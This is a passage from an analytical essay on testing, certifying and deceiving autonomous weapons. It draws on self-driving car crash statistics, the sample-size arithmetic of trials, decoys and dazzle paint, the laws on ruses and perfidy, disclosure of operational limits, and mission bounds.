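| Unexpected action by others | 33% | A collision throws a pedestrian into the car's path | A family runs towards the target to help someone |
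| Missed detection | 10% | The car hits a pole or a gate | The weapon overlooks people next to the target |
| Planning mistake | 7% | The car sees a cyclist but passes unsafely | The weapon identifies the target but attacks across a school |

The largest category consists of possible false detections, most of which Cummings infers from crashes in which the self-driving car braked hard and another vehicle hit it from behind. Only about 30 per cent of human drivers' crashes are of this type, so something is probably wrong, but some of the self-driving cars may have braked for good reason.

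A false detection is also worse in a weapon, because it ends in an attack instead of a needless stop.

According to Cummings, developers anticipated only the missed detections and planning mistakes, which together make up 17 per cent of the crashes. The other two categories became apparent after the cars were on the road. She concludes that simulation alone cannot prepare a data-driven system for use, because engineers can only simulate problems they have thought of.

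The best-known case involved a car from Cruise, a rival of Waymo, in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian at night and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The car braked hard but struck her, and she ended up underneath it, where it had no sensors. It then moved to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

Pulling over is a standard way to reach a minimal risk condition. Here it added to the injuries, because the car's software had lost track of the person it had just detected. The car's motion sensors had registered a collision, and a human driver would probably have connected the collision with the missing person and stayed still. Cummings adds that the car had predicted the first collision at least seven seconds ahead, yet sped up as it approached. The car would have passed a test of whether it could pull over safely,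 unless the test included a dummy under the car.

A weapon's safe state needs testing in the same way, under the conditions that lead to it. A munition that can find a disposal point on a clear day may fail to find one after an explosion has damaged its wing.

### Can a good record and a bad edge go together?

Waymo's figures are much more encouraging than Cummings's. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that in more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company's cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety* describes an independent study covering about 50 million miles, which found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

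These results don't contradict Cummings's percentages, which show how the crashes divide up rather than how many there were. Her data come from 2023, when Cruise was still operating driverless cars, so the shares may be different now.

She does object to the comparison itself, arguing that no company runs a truly self-driving car. All of them rely on remote staff who interpret scenes or give the car commands, so she considers it false to say that AI drives better than people. Passengers may not mind, because the cars and their remote staff together still crash less than human drivers. But the distinction matters for weapons. If testers show that a drone is safe while an operator is available to help, their results apply only to the drone and operator together. If an enemy then jams the link, the drone has to operate alone, which nobody has tested.

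The record up to June also does not contradict the November bar on freeway driving. Almost all of the 270 million miles were ordinary driving, so a company can have an excellent average while its cars repeatedly mishandle one rare situation. An army that reported only its weapon's overall accuracy could hide the same weakness.

Cummings is less convincing on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. She considers it "highly unsuitable" for weapons because it makes things up, reasons poorly about space and cannot reliably do mathematics. Her evidence comes mostly from tests of GPT-4 and older models, including a 2023 study in which the best spatial accuracy was 53 per cent. Newer models are so much better, especially at mathematics, that these results no longer describe the technology. Her case for testing doesn't depend on these results because it is based on evidence from self-driving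 cars.

### How many trials are enough?

Suppose that testers want to show that a weapon mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for targets, the rate in the earlier specification. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The testers need enough trials that a weapon with an error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run:

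0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

Because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, statisticians shorten this to the rule of three, under which the number of error-free trials needed for 95 per cent confidence is three divided by the error rate. If one error occurs, the number of trials needed rises by more than half.

| Error rate to rule out | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed with one error |
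|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

Thirty perfect firings of an expensive munition would therefore support only an error rate below about 1 in 10.

California requires a company to complete 50,000 test miles with light vehicles before moving to the next stage. Even if the company had no crashes, the rule of three would exclude only crash rates above 60 per million miles, about 15 times the human rate in the independent study. Showing that the cars did better than people would take some 740,000 miles without a crash. California also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the hardware, software and operations are safe.

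Running 3,000 trials of vehicle recognition need not be expensive. Testers could mount the weapon's camera and software on an ordinary aircraft, without a warhead, and fly it over a busy region. The aircraft would pass thousands of civilian vehicles in a day, and the testers could count how many the weapon would have attacked.

Independent trials are hard to get. Three thousand images of 30 lorries are closer to 30 trials than to 3,000, and a day's traffic on one road shares the same light, weather and local makes of vehicle. The trials must also resemble the conditions of use. If the testers want the same confidence for every combination of two landscapes, three kinds of light and two seasons, they need 12 sets of 3,000, or 36,000 trials. A smaller ODD needs fewer sets, which is a practical reason to keep it narrow.

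Testers need to count missed targets and also run separate trials for the edge of the domain. To show that a munition fails to detect snow in fewer than 1 in 100 snow-covered landscapes, they would have to fly it above 300 different ones without a failure, then do the same for smoke and every other condition it has to infer.

All this evidence is about one version of the software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that earlier versions drove. Testers can replay recorded images to a new version to check that it still gets the old cases right. But they can't replay a whole flight if the new version would have flown a different route.

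### Why weapons have no mileage

Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week, so its cars meet rare situations every day. According to the California Assembly, they drove 61.5 million miles in California alone between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Over 12 months, self-driving companies reported 927 crashes to the federal regulator. When three cars entered a closed freeway, the DMV acted within a week.

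Most weapons stay in storage. An army may launch a few hundred in a month and then none for years, and the next launches may be in a different country and against different equipment. A one-way munition destroys its own sensors, and the place it struck may be behind enemy lines, so the army may never find out whether the munition hit a howitzer or a crane. By contrast, a car crash leaves a damaged car, and usually a driver, a police report and an insurance claim.

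The war in Ukraine has produced many drone attacks, often recorded on video, so some armed forces now have far better data than they had a few years ago. But the video from a one-way drone stops at impact, and the hit rates CSIS reported measure how often drones reached their targets, not how often the target was wrong. Cummings notes that militaries do not share their problems with AI on the battlefield.

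Car companies are secretive too, though less so. Cummings complains that they don't share what they learn from crashes, whereas airlines shared accident reports in the 1990s and so solved many of the problems with automated cockpits. Allies that buy the same munition could likewise report mistaken attacks to each other without publishing anything, so that all of them learn from the first mistake.

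### Certification before use

Cummings's remedy is certification, which she first proposed in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) as "meaningful human certification" in place of "meaningful human control". She wants people to make the important decisions before the attack. A senior commander would certify that the target is legitimate under stated conditions. Separately, the makers and the armed forces would certify that the weapon can identify such a target better than a person could.

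Two disasters show why both are necessary. In 1999 an American satellite-guided bomb struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. Certifying the bomb would not have helped, because planners had confused the embassy with a warehouse about 500 yards away. In 1994 American fighter pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. A machine that could reliably tell the two helicopter models apart might have saved them.

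In 2019 Cummings thought weapons could already meet her standard against fixed, well-mapped targets such as bridges, but not against moving ones. Image-recognition software at the time failed to recognize vehicles in unusual positions, such as a bus on its side, which are rare on roads but may be common on a battlefield. She also argued that if machines ever proved better than people at identifying moving targets, armies would be obliged to use them.

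It is harder to show that a machine does better than a person for weapons than for cars. Waymo can compare itself with human drivers because police and insurers have recorded millions of ordinary crashes. Nobody has comparable data on how often soldiers attack the wrong vehicle, and the rate would vary widely with the light, the distance and how frightened the soldiers were. To make the comparison, testers would have to put trained soldiers through the same trials as the machine.

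In her 2026 paper, she asks governments to pay for physical test ranges and to develop shared testing protocols through the United Nations, NATO or other partnerships. Stumborg and colleagues provide 565 questions about risk that could be used in such protocols. Buyers can turn the questions into contract requirements, and commanders can use them as a checklist. One group of questions concerns whether testing covered the full complexity of the place where the weapon will operate, and another concerns whether a longer or wider mission would invalidate the original risk assessment.

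Cummings also wants the burden of proof to fall on manufacturers and the armed forces that buy from them. American arms makers are indemnified against accidents on the battlefield, and she would end that protection, especially for autonomous weapons. A company that might have to pay for a wrong attack would have a reason to report bad test results before the weapon was sold.

However, if 83 per cent of the crashes in her own evidence belonged to categories that developers discovered only on real roads, a test range would probably miss many of a weapon's failures too. A range has no panicking civilians or half-destroyed towns, and its staff stage the situations they expect. A certificate based on range tests should therefore be provisional. California makes companies start with a safety driver on board, and an army could likewise require a person to approve every target during a weapon's first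 months in the field. The army would record each refusal and withdraw the certificate whenever the software or the conditions changed substantially.

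## What changes when an enemy is trying to deceive the system?

Road statistics average a system's errors over conditions that mostly occur by chance, such as fog or a swerving cyclist. An enemy looks for the conditions in which a weapon performs worst and then tries to create them, so a weapon with a low average error rate may still fail badly in use.

### The average and the worst case

Suppose a weapon makes a mistake in 0.1 per cent of encounters under almost all conditions. Under one rare condition, perhaps an unusual kind of smoke, it makes a mistake half the time. If the rare condition turns up by chance in 0.1 per cent of encounters, the average error rate is about 0.15 per cent:

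(0.999 × 0.001) + (0.001 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0015

That is about 15 mistakes in 10,000 encounters. If an enemy can produce the smoke every time, the same weapon makes 5,000.

A system's average error rate is Σ pᵢeᵢ, where pᵢ is how often condition *i* occurs and eᵢ is the error rate in that condition. On a road, weather and traffic set the frequencies. An enemy tries to make the condition with the highest error rate more common, and can raise the average a lot without complete control over the frequencies.

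| How often the rare condition occurs | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of encounters, by chance | 0.15% |
| 1% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 50% |

This affects what engineers should fix first. Halving the weapon's errors in ordinary conditions would lower the average to about 0.1 per cent, and cutting its errors in smoke from 50 to 5 per cent would lower it by almost the same amount. A car maker could reasonably choose the cheaper improvement, but a weapon maker should reduce the errors in smoke, because otherwise an enemy could still use smoke to make the weapon fail half the time.

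An enemy can also create new conditions. A tester filming ordinary military traffic in 2025 would not have seen a lorry with zebra stripes, but by June 2026 Russia had painted some that way. The natural frequency of striped lorries was roughly zero, so no number of random trials would have shown how the software responded to them.

### Three things an enemy might want

The enemy's simplest aim is to make the weapon abort its attack. The imaginary munition specified earlier breaks off when it meets smoke or loses satellite navigation, so a howitzer's crew could stop it with a bonfire or a jammer. Nobody is hurt and the weapon has worked as designed, but every exclusion in the operational design domain (ODD) gives the enemy another way to stop it. An army that has lost ten munitions to bonfires will probably ask to remove the smoke rule, even if the rule was there to protect civilians.

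The Department of Defense's directive says that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, so it doesn't treat a weapon that never fires as the ideal.

A more dangerous deception makes the target profile match the wrong object while the weapon still appears to be inside its ODD. The light is good, the air is clear, the link works and the system classifies the shape below as a howitzer. A monitor that checks each condition would find them all met. Usually the object is a decoy and the attacker wastes a munition. But an enemy who understood the profile well enough might make it match a house full of people, or the attacker's own vehicles. The enemy could do this by feeding the system false data, which Scharre (2016) calls "spoofing" in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, or by exploiting the system's predictable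 behavior, which he calls "behavioral hacking".

Disguise, by contrast, stops a real target from matching the profile, so the weapon flies past it and its software registers nothing unusual.

An enemy can also use the exclusions for protection. If an ODD rules out main roads and a strip on either side, the enemy can move howitzers along those roads without being attacked by the system. The people who live there may then be in more danger than before, because the attacker may use ordinary artillery instead. The law forbids using civilians as shields, but an attacker still owes those civilians the usual precautions when the enemy breaks that rule, so a designer can't remove an exclusion simply because an enemy has abused it.

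### Decoys before and after AI

Militaries used decoys to deceive people long before software could identify targets. During NATO's air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav forces set out dummy tanks, guns and bridges to mislead pilots, who mostly stayed above 15,000 feet. NATO first said it had hit about 120 tanks, then reduced the figure to 93. Newsweek reported in 2000 that US Air Force investigators on the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks. The Air Force stood by the higher figure, and Yugoslav troops may have towed wrecks away, so it is unclear how much of the gap decoys caused.

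Both sides in Ukraine use decoys heavily. In January 2026 a drone from Russia's elite Rubicon group struck what looked like an F-16 at an air base about 200 kilometres behind the front. The aircraft was a dummy, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia just blew up a fake F-16* (2026). A person may well have picked the target from a video feed, so the strike is better evidence about decoys than about AI.

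Russia also uses decoys to attack. ABC News' *Operation False Target* reported, citing two sources, that more than half the drones aimed at Ukraine in late 2024 were unarmed. They looked the same as armed drones on military radar. A battery that fired at every drone would waste more than half its shots, but waiting to be certain which ones were armed would let warheads through.

The zebra stripes painted on Russian lorries are the clearest recent attempt to deceive target-recognition software specifically. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) describes Ural and KAMAZ lorries covered, wheels included, in white stripes or leaf-like swirls. The patterns resemble the "dazzle" paint that the Royal Navy used in the First World War to make a ship's course and speed hard to judge through a periscope.

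Recognition software learns from thousands of labelled pictures. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's Royal Military Academy explains in Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI* (2026) that the software picks up texture, markings and colour as well as shape. Russian vehicles tend to share the same camouflage and markings, so the target profile comes to include features that a crew can paint over in an afternoon. If the match then drops below the threshold for an attack, the weapon does not fire. A threshold that designers set high to protect civilians therefore also makes it easier for a repainted lorry to avoid attack.

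Nobody has published figures on how well the paint works. It has little effect on infrared sensors, especially at longer wavelengths, and makes a lorry much easier for people to spot. Newdick also points out that software could learn to detect the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Chapple, in *Zebra Trucks*, reports that AI experts expect any vivid pattern to work only for a short time. In the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas, who studies the problem, describes a cycle in which developers retrain the software on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the crews change the paint, and the developers have to start again.

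How much the paint helps depends on how often crews change the pattern and how quickly developers adapt to it. If developers needed ten days to adapt, a pattern changed every 30 days would help for a third of the time. If crews repainted every week, the developers would never catch up. For comparison, CSIS reports that the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian system that recognises aircraft and missiles by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of weapon.

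Faster retraining can put civilians at risk. The simplest way to recognise disguised lorries is to accept a looser match, but a looser profile will also match more civilian lorries. An enemy who only wants to hide can therefore raise the false-match rate for civilian vehicles.

### What two kinds of experiment found

*Four Battlegrounds* (2023) recounts a story from the American defence research agency DARPA that shows how differently people and software can see the same scene. Engineers spent six days training a robot to detect people by having US Marines walk around near it. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach the robot undetected, and all eight succeeded. They used improvised disguises and moved in odd ways instead of walking, which any sentry would have noticed at once. The robot missed them because it had learned to recognise Marines who were walking.

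This was one informal trial with an early system, and newer software would probably do better against the same tricks. But the Marines didn't need technical knowledge to win; they only had to do something the engineers had not thought of.

Academic researchers have attacked image classifiers more systematically. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign. A person would still have recognised the sign, but a classifier misclassified it as a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of the video frames from a moving car. The same year, Athalye and colleagues made a plastic turtle that a person would have recognised as a toy turtle but a classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

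These researchers could study the classifiers in detail before attacking them, which an enemy usually can't do with a weapon. CSIS reports that Ukrainian firms encrypt the AI software on their drones to make copying difficult. But drones often crash in enemy territory, where engineers can copy the hardware within weeks. An enemy who can't read the software can still test several kinds of decoy to see which ones attract drones.

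Such failures are also hard for the weapon's own systems to detect. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a targeting model trained on forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. A model's performance can drop quickly outside its training data, sometimes because of differences that a person would consider irrelevant, and its reasoning is too opaque for anyone to audit with confidence. An ODD could exclude deserts, but it couldn't usefully exclude "anything the enemy has made to look like something else", because no sensor can check for that.

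Designers can still choose features that are hard to hide or fake. A radar has to transmit to work, so it can't hide its signal for long, although a cheap transmitter may be able to imitate it. A running engine gives off heat whatever colour the lorry is. If a profile requires several such features at once, each detected by a different sensor, a decoy has to reproduce them all, but the weapon will also miss more real targets.

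### Ruses and perfidy

Most of this deception is lawful. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions expressly permits ruses of war, and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. An army may set out inflatable tanks, hide a lorry under branches or paint stripes on it.

Perfidy is different because it abuses the protection that the law gives people. It means leading an enemy to believe that the law requires them to spare a person or thing, while intending to betray that belief. The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy this way. Its examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

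| Deception | Status under the protocol |
|---|---|
| A dummy howitzer in a field | Lawful ruse |
| Stripes that confuse recognition software | Lawful ruse |
| A red cross on an ammunition lorry | Unlawful misuse of the emblem, even if nobody is hurt |
| The attacker's own markings on an enemy lorry, to avoid attack | Unlawful, though not perfidy |
| Soldiers who raise their hands, then shoot those who come to accept their surrender | Perfidy, if they kill or injure anyone |

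A lawful decoy can still endanger civilians. For example, a rubber tank in a school playground may draw a bomb. Each side has a duty to protect the civilians under its control from the dangers of military operations, as far as feasible.

The rule on perfidy refers to the confidence of an adversary, and its drafters in the 1970s had people in mind. Suppose a weapon's software spares anyone with raised hands, and soldiers raise their hands to get past it and then kill the troops behind it. It makes more sense to say that the soldiers betrayed a commander's confidence than that they deceived only a machine, because the commander accepted that software rule on the basis that the law protects people who surrender. If deceiving the software didn't count as perfidy, soldiers could lawfully abuse a protection once it was automated.

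If enemy troops often fake surrender, an army will also be tempted to have designers make its software ignore raised hands, and the weapon may then kill soldiers who really are surrendering. Human soldiers face the same temptation, but they can make an exception for a particular person.

### Who should see the limits?

A car's ODD protects people partly because they know about it. An owner who has read that a system works only on motorways can avoid using it in town, and a city that knows where driverless taxis operate can prepare its fire crews. But an enemy who obtained a weapon's ODD could hide from the weapon in conditions it wasn't designed for.

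Armed forces currently disclose much less than an ODD would contain. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the senior review for autonomy or would go through it, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the review had ever stopped a weapon. Outsiders also can't judge how officials interpret the directive's main standard, an "appropriate level" of human judgement, because, as Human Rights Watch (2023) complains, the directive doesn't define that level or say who decides what it is.

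Much of this could be public without helping an enemy. The number of weapons that passed or failed review reveals nothing about how to defeat any of them. The same is true of a rule never to target people. The visibility at which a camera starts to confuse cranes with howitzers is a real secret. A state could therefore divide the information by audience:

| Audience | What a state could show | What it would keep back |
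|---|---|---|
| The public | Numbers of reviews and refusals, banned types of target, longest permitted search | How well the weapon recognises targets |
| Treaty partners, who may be enemies one day | Test procedures, and physical limits such as battery life | Software and results for each condition |
| Allies | Conditions in which the weapon may mistake friendly or civilian vehicles for targets | Details of the software |
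| Reviewers with security clearance | Everything, including the tricks that worked in tests | Nothing |

Allies have a strong claim to the information in the third row because their own crews may be in the area. The British airmen killed in the 2003 Patriot shootdown were flying near an ally's battery, and their government had good reason to want to know what that battery's computer might misclassify as a missile.

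Treaty partners are the hardest audience. A state could partly address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the ODD before the weapon enters service. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the contents. After a disputed attack, the state could show the file to agreed investigators, who would recalculate the code to confirm that the government hadn't rewritten the limits to suit what happened. That wouldn't prove that the limits were sensible or that the weapon had obeyed them.

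Designers shouldn't rely too heavily on secrecy. Since the nineteenth century, cryptographers have followed the principle that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A weapon has no equivalent of a key, and the enemy can watch it fail day after day. A weapon that would become dangerous to civilians as soon as its ODD leaked shouldn't be used even while the ODD is secret.

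### Pranksters, traders and armies

Car makers can't assume that every unusual condition is an accident, because people attack cars too. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, which in effect forced an ODD exit. The stop-sign stickers were a warning about roads as well.

An army has far more means to deceive an autonomous weapon than a prankster with a traffic cone has to deceive a self-driving car. It has a budget, laboratories and a strong reason to keep trying. The laws of war also permit decoys, whereas police can arrest someone who tampers with a road sign. Scharre observes that everyone who runs a nuclear power plant or a spacecraft wants it to work safely, but a military system exists because of an adversary.

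Financial markets lie in between, because traders compete but a regulator watches them. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index fell by almost 10 per cent within minutes after an automated sale set off other trading programs. American prosecutors later charged a trader in London with manipulating the market. Scharre treats this as a case of behavioural hacking, though researchers still dispute what caused the crash. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices drop too fast. In war, no regulator can stop the fighting when two sides' machines start to react to each other, so each army has to build similar safeguards into its own systems.

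### Testing against people who want the weapon to fail

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive already requires weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, so a weapon that attacks a decoy has failed by the department's definition, even if its software ran without error. Before a weapon goes into service, testers must also show that developers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

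These requirements are better than anything in the driving standards, but they leave a lot open. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. It is also unclear whether a new coat of paint would be a big enough change in countermeasures to trigger another senior review. Software changes also require new tests to make sure that the safety features still work, and those tests take time when the military needs to respond quickly to the enemy's repainting. In urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review.

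A useful test would resemble the Marines' day with the robot. The army would give a "red team" some money, a few weeks and permission to use any trick, then record the highest error rate the team could produce. A result such as "the team got the weapon to attack a dummy in six of ten attempts, after nine days" is more informative about war than an average over thousands of random encounters. If the team fails to fool the weapon, that is only weak evidence that an enemy would fail too, because the enemy may be cleverer or have more time. No equivalent of the rule of three can bound the error rate that an ingenious enemy could cause. The best an army can do is keep paying people to try to fool its weapons after they enter service, and narrow the ODD whenever somebody succeeds.

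### People fall for decoys too

Human judgement is not a reliable defence against deception, as the pilots over Kosovo found. CSIS reports that decoys and camouflage in Ukraine confuse operators as well as algorithms, and that software can sometimes detect small differences that a tired person would miss. Good deception also targets whole organisations. Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* describes how Ukrainian teams stay near fake Patriot batteries, move the dummy launchers and tend to them after a strike, which gives Russian analysts false confidence that the strike hit a real battery.

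Copies of the same software tend to be fooled together, which is mostly not true of people. If a decoy has a 30 per cent chance of fooling any one attacker, five pilots judging it independently will all be fooled about once in 400 attempts. Five munitions with identical software and the same view will tend to give the same answer, so all five may be fooled 30 per cent of the time. The average number of wasted attacks is the same, but the chance of a complete failure is more than a hundred times higher. Pilots lose much of the advantage of independent judgement if they have all read the same mistaken intelligence report.

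People can also ask whether a situation makes sense. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were approaching. Scharre recounts how the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. No enemy caused that false alarm, but similar reasoning helps against decoys. For example, an analyst may wonder why anyone would leave an F-16 in the open within range of enemy drones.

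A machine and a person together are harder to deceive than either alone, because the tricks that work on one may expose the enemy to the other. A lorry painted with stripes may get past the software, but an operator watching a screen will notice it immediately. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), remote operators still fly battlefield drones, which limits the paint's usefulness for now. Such paint will become more useful as software takes over more of the search.

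### Limits that work even when recognition fails

Mission bounds are less vulnerable to deception than anything that depends on recognising the target. Even an enemy who completely fools a munition's camera hasn't changed its clock or battery. If the munition may search only one square for 12 minutes, any mistake it makes will be within that square and those 12 minutes, unless someone has also falsified its position.

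Commanders can use bounds to limit how much one decoy achieves. Newdick's outlet has described a scenario in which each drone in a wave gets its own "kill box", mainly so that two drones don't attack the same target. If the boxes don't overlap, they also ensure that a convincing dummy can attract only one drone, whereas without boxes it might attract the whole wave.

Bounds are also harder for an enemy to learn than the edges of an ODD, because a commander chooses new bounds for every launch. Over months of trial and error, an enemy may work out that the weapon can't see through smoke, but not that today's search ends at 14:12 or stops short of the river.

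Tight bounds don't protect people who live next to a decoy inside the square, and they don't stop one trick from working on many munitions. Scharre's main fear is that an autonomous weapon, and every other weapon of the same type, will keep attacking the wrong targets until they run out of ammunition. If an army launches 40 munitions together and the enemy has a trick that works on all of them, the army could make 40 wrong attacks. Launching four at a time, and checking what they hit before sending the next four, would limit the wrong attacks to four. To check, the army would need a reconnaissance drone over the area with a link that the enemy hasn't jammed.
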